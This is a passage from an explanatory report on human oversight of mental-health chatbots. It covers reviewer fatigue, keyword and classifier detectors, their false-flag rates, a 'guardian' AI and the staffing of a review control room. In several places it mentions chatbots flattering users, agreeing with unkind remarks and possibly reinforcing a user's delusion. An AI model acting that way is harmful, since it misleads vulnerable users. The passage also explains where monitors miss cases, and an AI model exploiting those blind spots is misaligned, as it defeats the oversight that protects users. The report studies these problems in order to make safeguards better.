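Mitchell and colleagues also expect overseers to lose skill over time. They cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", the idea that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. A counsellor who reads replies all day and no longer writes any could lose some of the judgment that made them a good reviewer. This is a position paper, and some of its most direct evidence comes from programmers who supervise coding agents. It seems reasonable to expect similar effects in people who review chats, but the size of those effects is unknown.

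The remedies they propose include rotating staff, teaching them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate friction to the interface. In chat review, the software could show the user's message first and ask the reviewer to note what a good answer needs before showing the draft. This would reduce anchoring, but if it doubled the time per check, the company in the example would need 56 reviewers a day instead of 28. Alan's compulsory ratings are a lighter form of friction. A physician has to rate every message, but a tired physician can click an icon without reading.

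### When full checking is worth it

Defenders of full checking first point out that the conversations are unpredictable. Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the Therabot trial with Jacobson, told Dartmouth that "patients can say anything to it, and it can say anything back". No test before launch can cover every exchange, and detection software may miss failures its developers did not anticipate. Heinz therefore wants staff who can intervene, possibly right away. According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), Therabot is now in beta testing, with trials in several clinical settings finishing or about to start, and he and Jacobson still press legislators and regulators to ensure clinician oversight.

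This argument is strong for a small trial. Reading one reply to every message in the Therabot trial would take about 230 hours at 30 seconds each, or roughly four hours a day over eight weeks. One committed person could do it, and MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety* reports that Jacobson personally monitored all the messages. But that person has to sleep, and use of Therabot rose at times such as the middle of the night. Reading a 3 a.m. message in the morning may be too late, so even a trial in which a person checks every message needs software that can wake someone.

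Checking every message is a sensible way to start with a new product, but finding no problems in a few hundred conversations does not show that problems are very rare. If an event does not occur in *n* independent cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). That upper limit is 3% for AMIE's 100 conversations, none of which was stopped. For Mo's 298 conversations, none of which was dangerous, it is 1%, or up to ten dangerous conversations a day in a service that handles a thousand. Lizée and colleagues accept that their sample may be too small to reveal rare but serious problems. A company that plans to relax full checking should therefore decide beforehand how many conversations it must read first, rather than stop after a few quiet weeks.

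The case for checking every message seems strongest with very ill users. They have more emergencies, each missed one could be fatal, and a reviewer who regularly finds something is more likely to stay alert. But none of these trials tested full checking with such users. Therabot's researchers excluded people with suicidal ideation, severe depression, mania or psychosis, according to Olisaeloka and colleagues. Even after this screening, staff made 15 safety contacts with a group of 106. AMIE's researchers excluded patients whose main complaint concerned mental health, VCounselor's excluded anyone with a diagnosed mental illness, and humans, rather than Mo, handled people in mental distress. A clinic that wanted to use a chatbot with more severely ill patients would probably need a clinician watching live, as with AMIE, and it might then be simpler for the clinician to have the conversation.

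Full checking also does little against gradual harm if reviewers share a queue and each sees single replies to hundreds of users in no particular order. Giving each reviewer the same 36 or so users every day would help, because someone could then notice the change in Owen from one week to the next.

### Whether people say less when someone is reading

Checking every message could also make users less honest. In 2014, Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California had 239 adults talk to an animated interviewer on a screen. Pacific Standard's *I’d Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* reports that participants spoke more openly and with less fear if they believed they were talking only to a computer. The researchers attributed this to participants' sense that nobody was observing or judging them.

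In a companion paper, *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues had either a human or a computer control the interviewer, and independently told participants that it was one or the other. Participants who believed a human was in control were more reluctant to disclose things and tried harder to make a good impression. Who was actually in control affected only how usable they found the system. If this carries over to chatbots, a reviewer affects what people write only if they know about the reviewer.

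Later findings are mixed. In *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend* (2024), disclosure scores were highest for a human doctor, lower for a doctor working with AI and lowest for AI alone. This suggests that some people would tell a supervised chatbot more than an unsupervised one. But scores were lower in psychiatry than in the other specialties, and this difference was largest for a doctor working with AI, the option most like a supervised therapy chatbot. *Key Considerations for Incorporating Conversational AI in Psychotherapy* (2019) mentions earlier studies in which people were more open with conversational AI about mental health symptoms but less open about binge drinking. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (2026) says that people may fear a chatbot's judgment less but also trust it less with something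 as serious as their health.

These experiments compare a computer with a human operator or doctor, not with a reviewer who silently reads the chat. Users might mind a reviewer less than an interviewer, or they might mind one more because the reviewer is a stranger who never introduces themselves. Therabot's participants formed a bond with the chatbot even though staff were reviewing its replies, and Jacobson thinks they felt comfortable because a bot would not judge them. The study had no unmonitored group, so nobody can tell whether participants held anything back.

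Whether human review makes users less open matters most for those who have told nobody else, as was true of most people in McBain and colleagues' survey who had asked a chatbot for advice. If these users don't mention suicidal thoughts because a stranger might read them, the reviewer will see a calmer conversation and have less reason to act.

A chatbot company could test whether full review makes users withhold things by randomly assigning them to full review or to review of flagged conversations only, and telling each group truthfully who reads what. It could then ask both groups, in a confidential questionnaire, whether they had kept anything from the chatbot and why. This design would avoid the deception that some researchers use. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (2026), for example, describes a trial of 263 people in which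 some were misled about whether an AI or a therapist had written their feedback.

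## Flagging the conversations that need a human

When a product has too many users for people to read every conversation, software has to select what they read. It flags messages or conversations that may show a problem for a reviewer or a second program to check. Nobody normally reads a conversation that has no flag, so reviewers will usually miss any problem the software fails to detect.

### Keyword rules, classifiers and second models

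Keyword rules are the simplest method. Developers write a list of phrases, such as "kill myself", and the software flags every message that contains one. Rules are fast, cheap and easy to inspect. But they flag "I'd kill myself if Dad saw this haircut" and miss "I don't want to wake up tomorrow" unless the list includes that phrase too.

Developers can add exceptions to escalation rules. *A Safety-Gated Multimodal AI Backend for Mental-Health Support* (2026) describes rules that escalate direct statements about suicide. The rules do not automatically escalate a message if the user denies suicidal thoughts, mentions someone else's self-harm or uses slang that contains a high-risk word. Such exceptions reduce false flags but may miss people in danger who deny it or ask on behalf of "a friend".

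A trained classifier learns which patterns distinguish crisis messages from non-crisis ones, using examples that clinicians have labelled. It scores each new message and flags those above a chosen threshold. It can recognise phrases that nobody listed, though it does worse with language unlike its training examples.

The third method uses a second language model, which reads the chat alongside the chatbot and follows written instructions about what to look for. Grow Therapy's coaching tool has one, according to *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026). A language model handles irony and context better, but it costs more to run and may give different results for the same conversation.

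Many products combine methods. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, uses a classifier that flags generously and then a slower language model that removes false flags. Sword Health, a digital health company, has a similar design. The two-stage design saves money and reviewers' time, but the second stage never receives the messages that the first one missed.

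### How much of the conversation the detector reads

Owen's chats show what a detector can find with more or less of the conversation:

| The detector reads | What it could find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| One message | His remark that everyone would have an easier time without him | The weeks of withdrawal that make the remark more worrying |
| One session | The same remark, and the assistant's question about dinner | Any change since earlier sessions |
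| Weeks of history | The move from exam worries to isolation and hopelessness | The missing assignments and anything else he never typed |

Stamatis and colleagues describe a user who had explained a private code to Ash. Shapes and symbols stood for things like suicidal thoughts and self-harm scars, and colours for the level of risk, with red meaning "about to do it". When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages, but Ash recognised the code and gave crisis resources.

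Reading weeks of history is harder, partly because the text is so long. In May 2026, OpenAI described "safety summaries", which carry safety-related context from earlier ChatGPT conversations into later ones. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake in a summary could affect how ChatGPT treats a user in later chats. The scores do not measure how many people at risk the summaries help to find.

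### How rare these conversations are

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the company's own estimates for ChatGPT:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the first row, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. One person can appear in several rows.

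ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* calculates that about 1.2 million of them showed signs of suicidal planning each week, and 560,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but no new percentages. If the earlier percentages still hold, the weekly totals have risen to about 1.35 million and 630,000.

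OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve. The company could count only the conversations its tools detected, so the totals may leave out people whose distress went undetected.

Signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm are more common in products for people who want psychological help. Clinicians who read 600 randomly chosen Ash conversations found such signs in six, or 1%.

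### Why most flags are false

Take one million messages with a base rate of 0.05%, as in OpenAI's estimate, and a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

1. There are 500 real cases and 999,500 harmless messages.
2. The detector catches 90% of the real cases, which is 450, and misses 50.
3. It wrongly flags 1% of the harmless messages, which is 9,995.
4. Reviewers receive 10,445 flags, of which 450 are real. The precision is 4.3%.

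In general, with base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*:

precision = *s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *b*))

When *b* is tiny, the false flags in the second term of the denominator far outnumber the true ones. Raising specificity to 99.9% cuts the false flags to about 1,000 and raises precision to 31%. Raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% instead would find all 50 missed cases but leave precision below 5%.

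A healthy user who sends 20 harmless messages a day to the 99% detector will get a false flag about once every five days. Over a few months, a reviewer might open that person's private conversations a dozen times or more.

A company can change the balance by moving the threshold. The settings below are invented, but the pattern is typical:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Real cases caught | Real cases missed | False flags | Precision |
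|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 95% | 495 | 5 | 49,975 | 1.0% |
| Medium | 90% | 99% | 450 | 50 | 9,995 | 4.3% |
| High | 70% | 99.9% | 350 | 150 | 1,000 | 26% |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches 100 more cases, with about 90 extra false flags for each. Lowering it from medium to low catches another 45, with almost 900 extra false flags for each. The company needs a better detector to reach 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity together.

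The right threshold depends on what a flag triggers. Showing a hotline number to someone who does not need it does little harm, so a low threshold makes sense. A mistaken call to a parent or the police can do real damage. A company could therefore use several thresholds for the same score and send cases that fall between them to a reviewer.

The number of reviewers also limits the choice of flagging rule, as it did when Stamatis and colleagues audited Ash. A language model judged each conversation four times. In the September 2025 sample of 10,000 conversations, it flagged 576 at least once, and reviewing the false flags took more time than the clinicians could sustain. For December, the researchers required three flags out of four, a rule that would have cut the September total to 258. None of the 318 conversations it would have dropped turned out to involve a user at risk who had received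 no crisis resources.

### How well detectors perform

The table compares detectors that researchers tested against human labels. The last column applies the formula above with the same 1% base rate for every detector, because the share of real cases in the tests ranged from 0.55% to 75%.

| Detector | Test material | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
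| Cerebral (2023) | 102,471 real messages | 97.5% | about 99.7% | 77% |
| Verily | 1,800 simulated messages | 99.0% | 99.2% | 56% |
| Verily | 794 messages written by people | 98.2% | 85.9% | 7% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | The same 1,800 | 41.9% | 99.9% | 81% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | The same 794 | 88.2% | 89.9% | 8% |
| Sword Health | 662 simulated conversations | 92% | 85% | 6% |
| Ash's audit model | 600 real conversations | 100% (6 of 6) | 99.2% | 55% |

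Cerebral, an American telehealth company, built a detector for urgent messages that patients sent to human clinicians. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, describe a keyword filter followed by a simple classifier. The filter alone had a precision of 5.7%. Adding the classifier raised it to 66%, and crisis specialists typically saw urgent messages within about ten minutes, compared with more than nine hours before.

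The filter missed phrases such as "tired of being alive" and "not exist". The paper reports that the filter missed four crises, but it also lists 28 crises among the messages that the filter excluded. If 28 is correct, the whole system's sensitivity was about 92% rather than 97.5%. Crises made up 0.55% of Cerebral's messages, eleven times the share that OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT. At that lower rate, the same detector's precision would be about 14%.

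*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reports excellent results for a filter from Verily, a health technology company, on messages written by language models. The test was fairly easy, because about 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger outright and the harmless ones concerned matters such as appointments, insurance and test results. Real chatbots also receive messages from people who are sad, angry or joking about death. The filter wrongly flagged 0.8% of the harmless messages written by language models, but 14% of those written by people.

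OpenAI's moderation model, a general content filter, missed 523 of the 900 simulated crisis messages. It was not designed to detect some of Verily's categories, such as neglect. Nelson and colleagues conclude that even the best detectors will produce many false alarms when crises are rare, and that people should check the flags.

Sword Health's system reads all earlier turns in a conversation. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) compared it with five psychologists' labels of simulated conversations. The system did no worse in conversations of 19 or more turns than in short ones, which is encouraging, though the conversations averaged only about 14 turns. The system and the psychologists differed by an average of 1.9 turns on when risk first appeared. When the psychologists disagreed with one another, they also differed by about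 two turns, so there is often no single correct moment for a flag.

The Ash audit is the most informative of these studies about chatbots because it used 20,000 real conversations. Psychologists reviewed the conversations that the audit model had flagged but Ash's live classifier had not, and confirmed that the classifier had missed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80 of them. The chatbot itself gave crisis resources in 77 of those 80, and the other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

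Both programs flagged another 456 conversations, which the psychologists did not review. Even if all of these were real cases, the classifier caught at most 85% of the real cases that the audit model found. The audit model caught all six cases used to measure its sensitivity, but with so few cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. Slingshot employs several of the researchers, and the sample included only users who had agreed to share their data.

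### A pilot in which no alert needed a phone call

Spring Health, an American mental health company, tested an early chatbot with 125 adults in autumn 2025. The company set a classifier to high sensitivity to alert clinicians in real time, and they reviewed each flagged transcript within two hours to decide whether to call the participant (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026, *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*).

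Over two weeks, ten participants (8%) triggered one alert each. Five alerts were for possible harm to self, two for possible harm to others and three for possible harm from others. The clinicians decided that none of the ten needed a call. The self-harm alerts came from people who mentioned death in connection with panic attacks or loved ones, or who felt like a burden, but none had expressed suicidal thoughts.

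The pilot shows that a small team can review alerts quickly. It provides little evidence of how the classifier would perform with people in danger, because the researchers excluded almost everyone at risk. People could not take part if they had reported thoughts of suicide or self-harm in the past two weeks, had a serious mental illness or were already in psychotherapy. With so few real cases, even a good detector would produce mostly false flags, and the pilot cannot provide a useful estimate of the classifier's sensitivity.

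In a less carefully selected group, the same 8% could mean something different. Feeling like a burden is a risk factor for suicide, and Owen wrote something close to that. The clinicians could dismiss those alerts after reading the transcripts of people who had recently denied suicidal thoughts in a questionnaire. A reviewer at a general assistant would have no such questionnaire from Owen and would need to read more of his history or ask him.

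### Dependence, flattery and delusion

Slow harms leave different signals, and a detector for suicidal messages will miss most of them.

Software can look for signs of dependence in what people write and how they use the product. OpenAI looks for signs of exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. A user saying they prefer the AI to real people is a fairly clear sign. Hours of use and late-night sessions are easy to count, but a student revising for exams may have many of both without being dependent.

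Ash's live classifier monitors only what the user writes, so it cannot detect flattery in the chatbot's replies. A detector that monitors both sides could check whether the chatbot ever questions the user's claims, and whether it does so less as the conversation gets longer.

A growing delusion can be hard to spot because the user may sound happy. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of someone who has not slept for two nights and enthusiastically says that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI said at the time that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger, and might even reinforce the idea by exploring it with curiosity.

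None of the evaluations above measures how well a detector finds dependence, flattery or a delusion that develops over weeks. Verily's filter has a category for psychosis, but the test used single messages. Stamatis and colleagues say their audit method would need separate validation for delusions and mania. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about emotional reliance. That score measures the chatbot's replies, so it does not show how many dependent users OpenAI can identify.

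Low base rates make the problem worse. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, the detector in the worked example would have a precision of 0.9%, which means more than 100 false flags for every correct one. Experts also disagree about what counts as a problem. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations for OpenAI, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so a detector's measured performance will depend on which clinicians label the data.

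Cerebral's data offer some hope of noticing trouble earlier. Swaminathan and colleagues tested the detector on harmless messages that patients had sent in the week before a crisis, and it flagged 88% of them. The researchers counted these flags as errors, but the flags may also mean that people write differently in the days before a crisis. If so, a flag could prompt someone to check on them sooner. But a reviewer cannot identify the dangerous day using a detector that flags nearly everything a distressed person writes.

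The company could also compare each user with their own past. Owen's late nights are unusual compared with his first week, though they might not stand out among millions of teenagers. To do this, the company would have to keep and analyse weeks of a teenager's private conversations, and somebody would have to test whether the method flags real problems more often than ordinary exam stress.

### A guardian AI

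Researchers at TU Dresden propose an independent "Guardian Angel" or "Good Samaritan" AI for chatbots that remember earlier conversations. It would look for early signs of risk, point the user to support and warn them about dangerous patterns in their chats. *EmoAgent* (2025) describes a related design, in which a second system reviews the conversation every three turns and advises the chatbot on how to respond. Its developers tested this design on simulated patients.

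A guardian could address slow harms better than a filter for single messages because it would follow the user over time. But its warnings to the user may fail if the user trusts the chatbot more than the guardian, as someone with a growing delusion might well do. To provide human oversight, the guardian would also have to send some of its warnings to a human overseer.

The main objection is that two similar models may miss the same cases. Suppose the chatbot and the guardian each miss 10% of 500 real cases. If their errors are independent, only about five cases will get past both, but if they fail on the same cases, all 50 will, and the guardian will have added nothing. Models trained on similar text could easily both misclassify Owen's last message as ordinary teenage self-pity.

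The Ash audit shows that a second layer can help, since the chatbot responded properly in 77 of the 80 cases that the classifier missed. But the two were different kinds of system, and the chatbot had information that the classifier lacked, such as the meaning of the user's code. Two copies of the same language model with the same transcript would probably miss more of the same cases.

Developers could make a guardian more independent by using a model from another company, training it on clinicians' labels or giving it different information. A guardian that is not given the chatbot's replies cannot be misled by them about the user, but it also cannot detect flattery in them. To find out how far the two systems' errors overlap, the company would need clinicians to read a random sample of conversations that neither system had flagged.

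## Staffing and equipping a control room

A flag helps a user only if someone reads it in time and can act on it. A control room is a staffed place, or an online console used from home, where overseers watch many conversations and can intervene. Gaube and colleagues describe a team in which each person has assigned responsibilities. In their hiring example, two overseers with loosely defined duties might each leave a doubtful case to the other.

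### From flag to handback

Suppose the company behind Owen's assistant has a control room. At 11:40 on a Tuesday night, its software flags his message that everyone would have an easier time without him. A well-run room might handle the flag like this:

1. Queue. The software ranks Owen's flag among those already waiting. Until someone opens it, the assistant switches to cautious replies that show crisis contacts and ask whether he is safe.
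2. First reader. A trained reader opens the case and can dismiss the flag, keep the case open for another look or send it to a senior colleague. On its own, the message could be a tired teenager's self-pity. After seeing the late nights and the remark about the summer, the reader sends it on.
3. Senior clinician. A licensed clinician assesses the risk. The Columbia scale, which Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026) calls the field standard, covers passive and active suicidal thoughts, a plan, intent, access to means and recent behaviour. Owen's chats only hint at the thoughts, so someone will have to ask him about the rest.
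4. Decision. The clinician decides whether to write to Owen, telephone his mother or do both, and who will do it.
5. Record. The clinician notes what the team knew, what it decided and why, and whom it contacted at what time.
6. Handback. Once the immediate danger has passed, the clinician decides whether the assistant may resume normal conversation, and names the person who will check on Owen on Wednesday.

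The handback is easy to neglect. In Common Sense Media's tests of consumer mental health apps, a user who had disclosed suicidal thoughts could open a new chat and start again as if nothing had happened. Wysa, an app with more than six million users, could not find a safety plan the tester had made earlier that day. An open case therefore has to stay attached to Owen's account, and the night shift has to pass it to the day shift.

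Sonar Mental Health, an American company whose coaches text with pupils, follows a set order at the decision step. The coach keeps talking to the young person while the company notifies the school and calls the emergency contact. If nobody answers, Sonar calls the local authorities. An adult decides on each call, so Sonar can withhold one when a parent may be part of the problem.

### What the console has to show

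Sonar's coaches work with an AI that suggests replies and gives them context from earlier conversations. The chatbot Alongside, which is for pupils aged roughly 9 to 18, sends alerts to staff at the pupil's school. Together, these two services and Alan's medical chat service already have several parts of the console that a control room would need.

| Part of the console | Already in use | Still a proposal |
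|---|---|---|
| Ranking by urgency | Alongside gives alerts a risk level | Moving a flag up the queue the longer it waits |
| Flagged passage and history | Sonar gives coaches context on past contact | A summary of several weeks, linked to the original messages |
| Reason for the flag | Sonar's AI points out possible concerns | A list of the exact signals that triggered the review |
| Controls | Sonar's coaches edit or replace drafts, and Alan's physicians hide messages and take over | A single control that pauses the AI in all of a user's open chats |
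| Record | Sonar's clinicians review transcripts | A log that ties each flag to a decision and a responsible role |
| Privacy | Alongside withholds the earlier chat from the school counsellor | Hiding names and contact details from the first reader |

A wrong risk level can cause staff to miss an emergency. During Common Sense Media's tests, Alongside marked at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", and a counsellor checking the dashboard might have overlooked it. Control room staff can reduce this danger by reading a few of the lowest-ranked cases on every shift. They also need a rule for mid-ranked flags, which could otherwise wait for hours while more urgent ones keep arriving.

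The first reader needs enough history to understand the flag but has little time. In five minutes, they can read about 1,200 words, far fewer than Owen wrote in three weeks. A summary can save time if each statement links to the message it summarizes, so the reader can check the two or three claims the decision depends on.

Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, propose a log of why software sent something to a person. Each entry records the signals that triggered the review, the passage the software flagged and the role that has to resolve the case. They built the system for medication instructions and have not tested it with users, but the idea suits chats well. Owen's entry might read "possible feeling of being a burden; messages after midnight on six of the last seven nights". The console should probably show the entry after the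 reader has seen the passage, to reduce anchoring.

A supervisor can also look for patterns in the log. If readers dismiss nearly every flag from one rule, the developers may need to change that rule. If escalations suddenly rise after an update to the chatbot, the update may be at fault.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control. They are writing about AI agents, but chat reviewers can have the same problem. A reviewer may lack permission to press the button, the user may have closed the app, or the company may have no phone number for the user. The company should therefore record how often pressing the button leads to contact with the user, and how long that takes.

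To protect privacy, each person should see only the details they need. The first reader can judge Owen's messages without his surname, school or address. The senior clinician needs those details only when it is time to call someone, and the console can log each time a clinician opens them.

In schools, a console that shows staff too much can harm pupils directly. Common Sense Media points out that some American states require school staff to tell parents if a pupil discloses their sexual or gender identity to a counsellor. A full transcript of a crisis chat could therefore expose something unrelated to the crisis. Alongside shares only the pupil's answers to its structured crisis questions, tells the pupil what it will share and lets them add a message. The counsellor therefore gets less context and may never see a remark from last week that would change the assessment.

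### How many reviewers the queue needs

A control room can plan its shifts as call centres do, by treating its flags as calls and using a formula known as Erlang C. The formula gives the average wait when calls arrive at random and join one line for the next free person. It is based on the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang's work on telephone queues in the early twentieth century.

Suppose 60 flags arrive each hour and each takes five minutes on average to review. That makes 300 minutes of work an hour, exactly what five reviewers can do. But some minutes bring no flags and others bring three or four. At least six reviewers have to be on duty, because five can never make up the time they lose in quiet minutes and their backlog would keep growing.

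Erlang C first gives the probability *P* that a new flag finds everyone busy. For *c* reviewers and a workload *a*, here 5:

*P* = *X* / (*X* + *Y*)

*X* = (*a*ᶜ / *c*!) × *c* / (*c* − *a*)

*Y* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᶜ⁻¹/(*c* − 1)!

*X* represents all the situations in which every reviewer is busy, and *Y* those in which at least one is free. The average wait then depends on how much spare capacity the room has:

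average wait = *P* × time per flag / (*c* − *a*)

With six reviewers, *P* is 59% and the wait is 0.59 × 5 / 1, or about 2.9 minutes. With eight, *P* falls to 17% and the wait to 0.17 × 5 / 3 minutes, or about 17 seconds.

| Reviewers on duty | Share of their time spent on flags | Flags that have to wait | Average wait | Flags that wait over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | All, eventually | Keeps growing | All, eventually |
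| 6 | 83% | 59% | 2.9 minutes | 22% |
| 7 | 71% | 32% | 49 seconds | 4% |
| 8 | 63% | 17% | 17 seconds | Under 1% |
| 9 | 56% | 8% | 6 seconds | Under 1% |

Cutting the number of reviewers from eight to six would make more than a fifth of flags wait over five minutes. A finance department may still see eight as wasteful, because they spend more than a third of their time without a flag.

The senior clinicians can become a worse bottleneck than the first readers. If a company hires plenty of readers but only one clinician, the people in most danger are left waiting. If 4.3% of flags are real, as in the earlier worked example, the clinicians receive about 2.6 real cases an hour. If each case takes 45 minutes of assessment, calls and notes, the same formula gives an average wait of about 18 minutes with three clinicians on duty, 3.5 minutes with four and less than a minute with five.

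A surge in flags can cause long waits in a control room with little spare capacity. Common Sense Media reports that 77% of Sonar's young users write late at night or early in the morning, so a room that follows office hours would have the fewest reviewers at its busiest times. Suppose flags rise from 60 to 90 an hour at 11 p.m. Eight reviewers can read up to 96 an hour, but the average wait for a flag climbs towards eight minutes if the surge lasts. Six can read only 72, so the backlog grows by 18 flags an hour. After three hours, 54 flags are waiting and a new one will take about 45 minutes to reach the front. Eleven reviewers would bring the average wait back to about 15 seconds.

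Erlang C assumes that flags arrive independently of each other, but an exam week or the death of a pupil can upset many users of the same service at once. The company can plan for exams from last year's figures, but it needs people on call for sudden events. In the meantime, ranking flags by urgency protects the most serious cases, if the software recognises them.

Staffing one seat around the clock takes roughly five employees, because a week has 168 hours, or 4.2 full-time jobs of 40 hours, and holidays, illness and training add to that. Keeping eight first readers and four clinicians on duty at all times therefore takes about 60 employees. With the 99% specific detector from the worked example and 20 messages per user a day, only about 7,000 users would generate 60 flags an hour, so there would be one employee for about every 115 users.

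With a better detector, the same first readers could cover many more users. At 99.9% specificity, the same 60 flags an hour would come from about 50,000 users. But about 19 of those flags would be real, and if each took a senior clinician 45 minutes, at least 15 senior clinicians would have to be on duty. Grouping each user's flags into a single case would reduce the number of clinicians needed, since someone in crisis often sends several alarming messages in a row.

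### Services that already watch many people at once

Sonar's texting service, called Sonny when schools first adopted it, is the closest match for a control room where people write the replies. *School Counselors Not Available?* (Jargon, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, describes staff who each monitored 15 to 25 chats at a time. Six people worked in shifts to cover more than 4,500 pupils from 8 a.m. to 2 a.m. Eastern time. If all six worked 40 hours a week and the service ran every day, about two were on duty at once.

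Sonar has since grown to support more than 25,000 young people in nine states around the clock, according to SecondMuse's *Meet Sonar* (2026), an interview with Sonar's founder by the firm behind an accelerator that supported it. Common Sense Media reports that a coach handles about 15 active threads on average and 30 or more within a peak hour. With 30 threads, a coach has two minutes an hour for each. That can work because texting is slow and only some pupils need attention at any moment, but two simultaneous emergencies would take up most of a coach's time.

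When Common Sense Media simulated crises involving signs of an eating disorder and of psychosis, Sonar phoned the emergency contact and notified the school within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. The coach kept texting throughout and told the young person about the call. This is a strong result, but it comes from one test account and does not show how long the same steps would take on a busy night.

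Evidence that the service improves pupils' mental health is weaker. No peer-reviewed study has evaluated the service. Sonar reports a 33% drop in referrals to clinicians and a 25% drop in disciplinary incidents at partner schools. Fewer referrals could mean that coaches helped early, or that some pupils who needed a clinician never saw one. Common Sense Media's assessment called getting a person on the phone quickly the standard for every product, and both Sonar and Alongside met it. SecondMuse writes that Common Sense Media called Sonar itself the standard.

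A Sonar coach sends every message and may have known the pupil for months, whereas a reviewer in a control room for AI conversations would meet Owen for the first time at his worst moment. Sonar's arrangement is also risky, because coaches may gradually come to approve the AI's suggestions without thinking. Robbie Torney, who leads AI assessments at Common Sense Media, says in *Mental Health Apps for Students Are Growing* (Prothero, 2026) that this risk is greater without proper training.

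Pupils may also overestimate how much attention they are getting. Michelle Herrera Rojas, a 17-year-old in California, told Jargon that she liked having someone "who's only focused on me". At the time, staff were each watching up to 25 chats. Hearing from Sonny made her feel that someone cared and motivated her to focus on her college applications, but a service should not lead pupils to expect undivided attention in an emergency.

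Crisis text lines supervise people rather than AI. At Crisis Text Line, a large American service, trained volunteers write to texters while paid supervisors follow the conversations and help with the most dangerous ones. Software moves high-risk texters to the front of the queue. In a 2022 study by Madelyn Gould and colleagues, almost 90% of suicidal texters who gave feedback said the conversation had helped, and almost half said they felt less suicidal. People who felt worse may have been less likely to give feedback, and the study had no comparison group.

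A supervisor at a text line has two advantages over a reviewer of AI chats. People who write to a crisis line know they are asking for help, so real cases are common. The volunteer can also say "I'm worried about this one" before any software flags it. Owen, by contrast, came for homework help, and his assistant showed no sign of concern.

The best evidence on outcomes comes from remote intensive care units. Nurses and physicians in a distant hub watch patients' vital signs and video, often with one nurse for 30 to 50 patients and one physician for 100 or more. In 2011, Craig Lilly and colleagues reported that hospital deaths among 6,290 patients fell from 13.6% to 11.8% after an American medical centre introduced such a hub. The centre changed other routines at the same time, including how staff followed best practice, so remote monitoring alone may not explain the improvement.

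An earlier, 2009 study by Eric Thomas and colleagues found no significant overall improvement in survival after adjusting for how ill the patients were. Local physicians had given the remote team full authority over fewer than a third of the patients, and for the rest it could intervene only in life-threatening emergencies. A control room could easily repeat this arrangement by hiring skilled reviewers who are allowed to read every conversation but rarely to intervene.

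The comparison with intensive care does not hold for monitoring patients or getting help to them. In intensive care, sensors measure a patient's heart rate every second, and a nurse a few steps away can act on a call from the hub. Owen's reviewer sees only what Owen chooses to type, and may not know whether anyone else is in the house.

### Working conditions

First readers do not have to be licensed clinicians if one is always available. Sonar's coaches have at least a bachelor's degree in psychology, social work or a similar field, and many previously worked for crisis lines. Before they support anyone, they complete 40 to 60 hours of training, including crisis practice and shadowing licensed staff. Licensed clinicians then watch their conversations live and give weekly training. No trial has compared this arrangement with other levels of qualification, but it fits the two steps of the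 review, in which the reader recognises that something may be wrong and the clinician decides what to do.

Reviewers of AI chats also need to learn how the chatbot fails. A former crisis counsellor may be excellent at recognising distress in a user's messages but still miss that the chatbot has agreed with every unkind thing the user said about his friends.

There is no good evidence on the right shift length for this job. Ann Rogers and colleagues found in 2004 that hospital nurses were about three times as likely to make an error when they worked 12.5 hours or more. Attention to rare events declines within half an hour, so reviewers should not spend a whole shift at the queue, even if it lasts only eight hours. They can alternate between reading flags, following up open cases and reviewing old ones. Managers have to count this other work when they decide how many seats to staff, since a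 reviewer who is telephoning a parent cannot also take the next flag.

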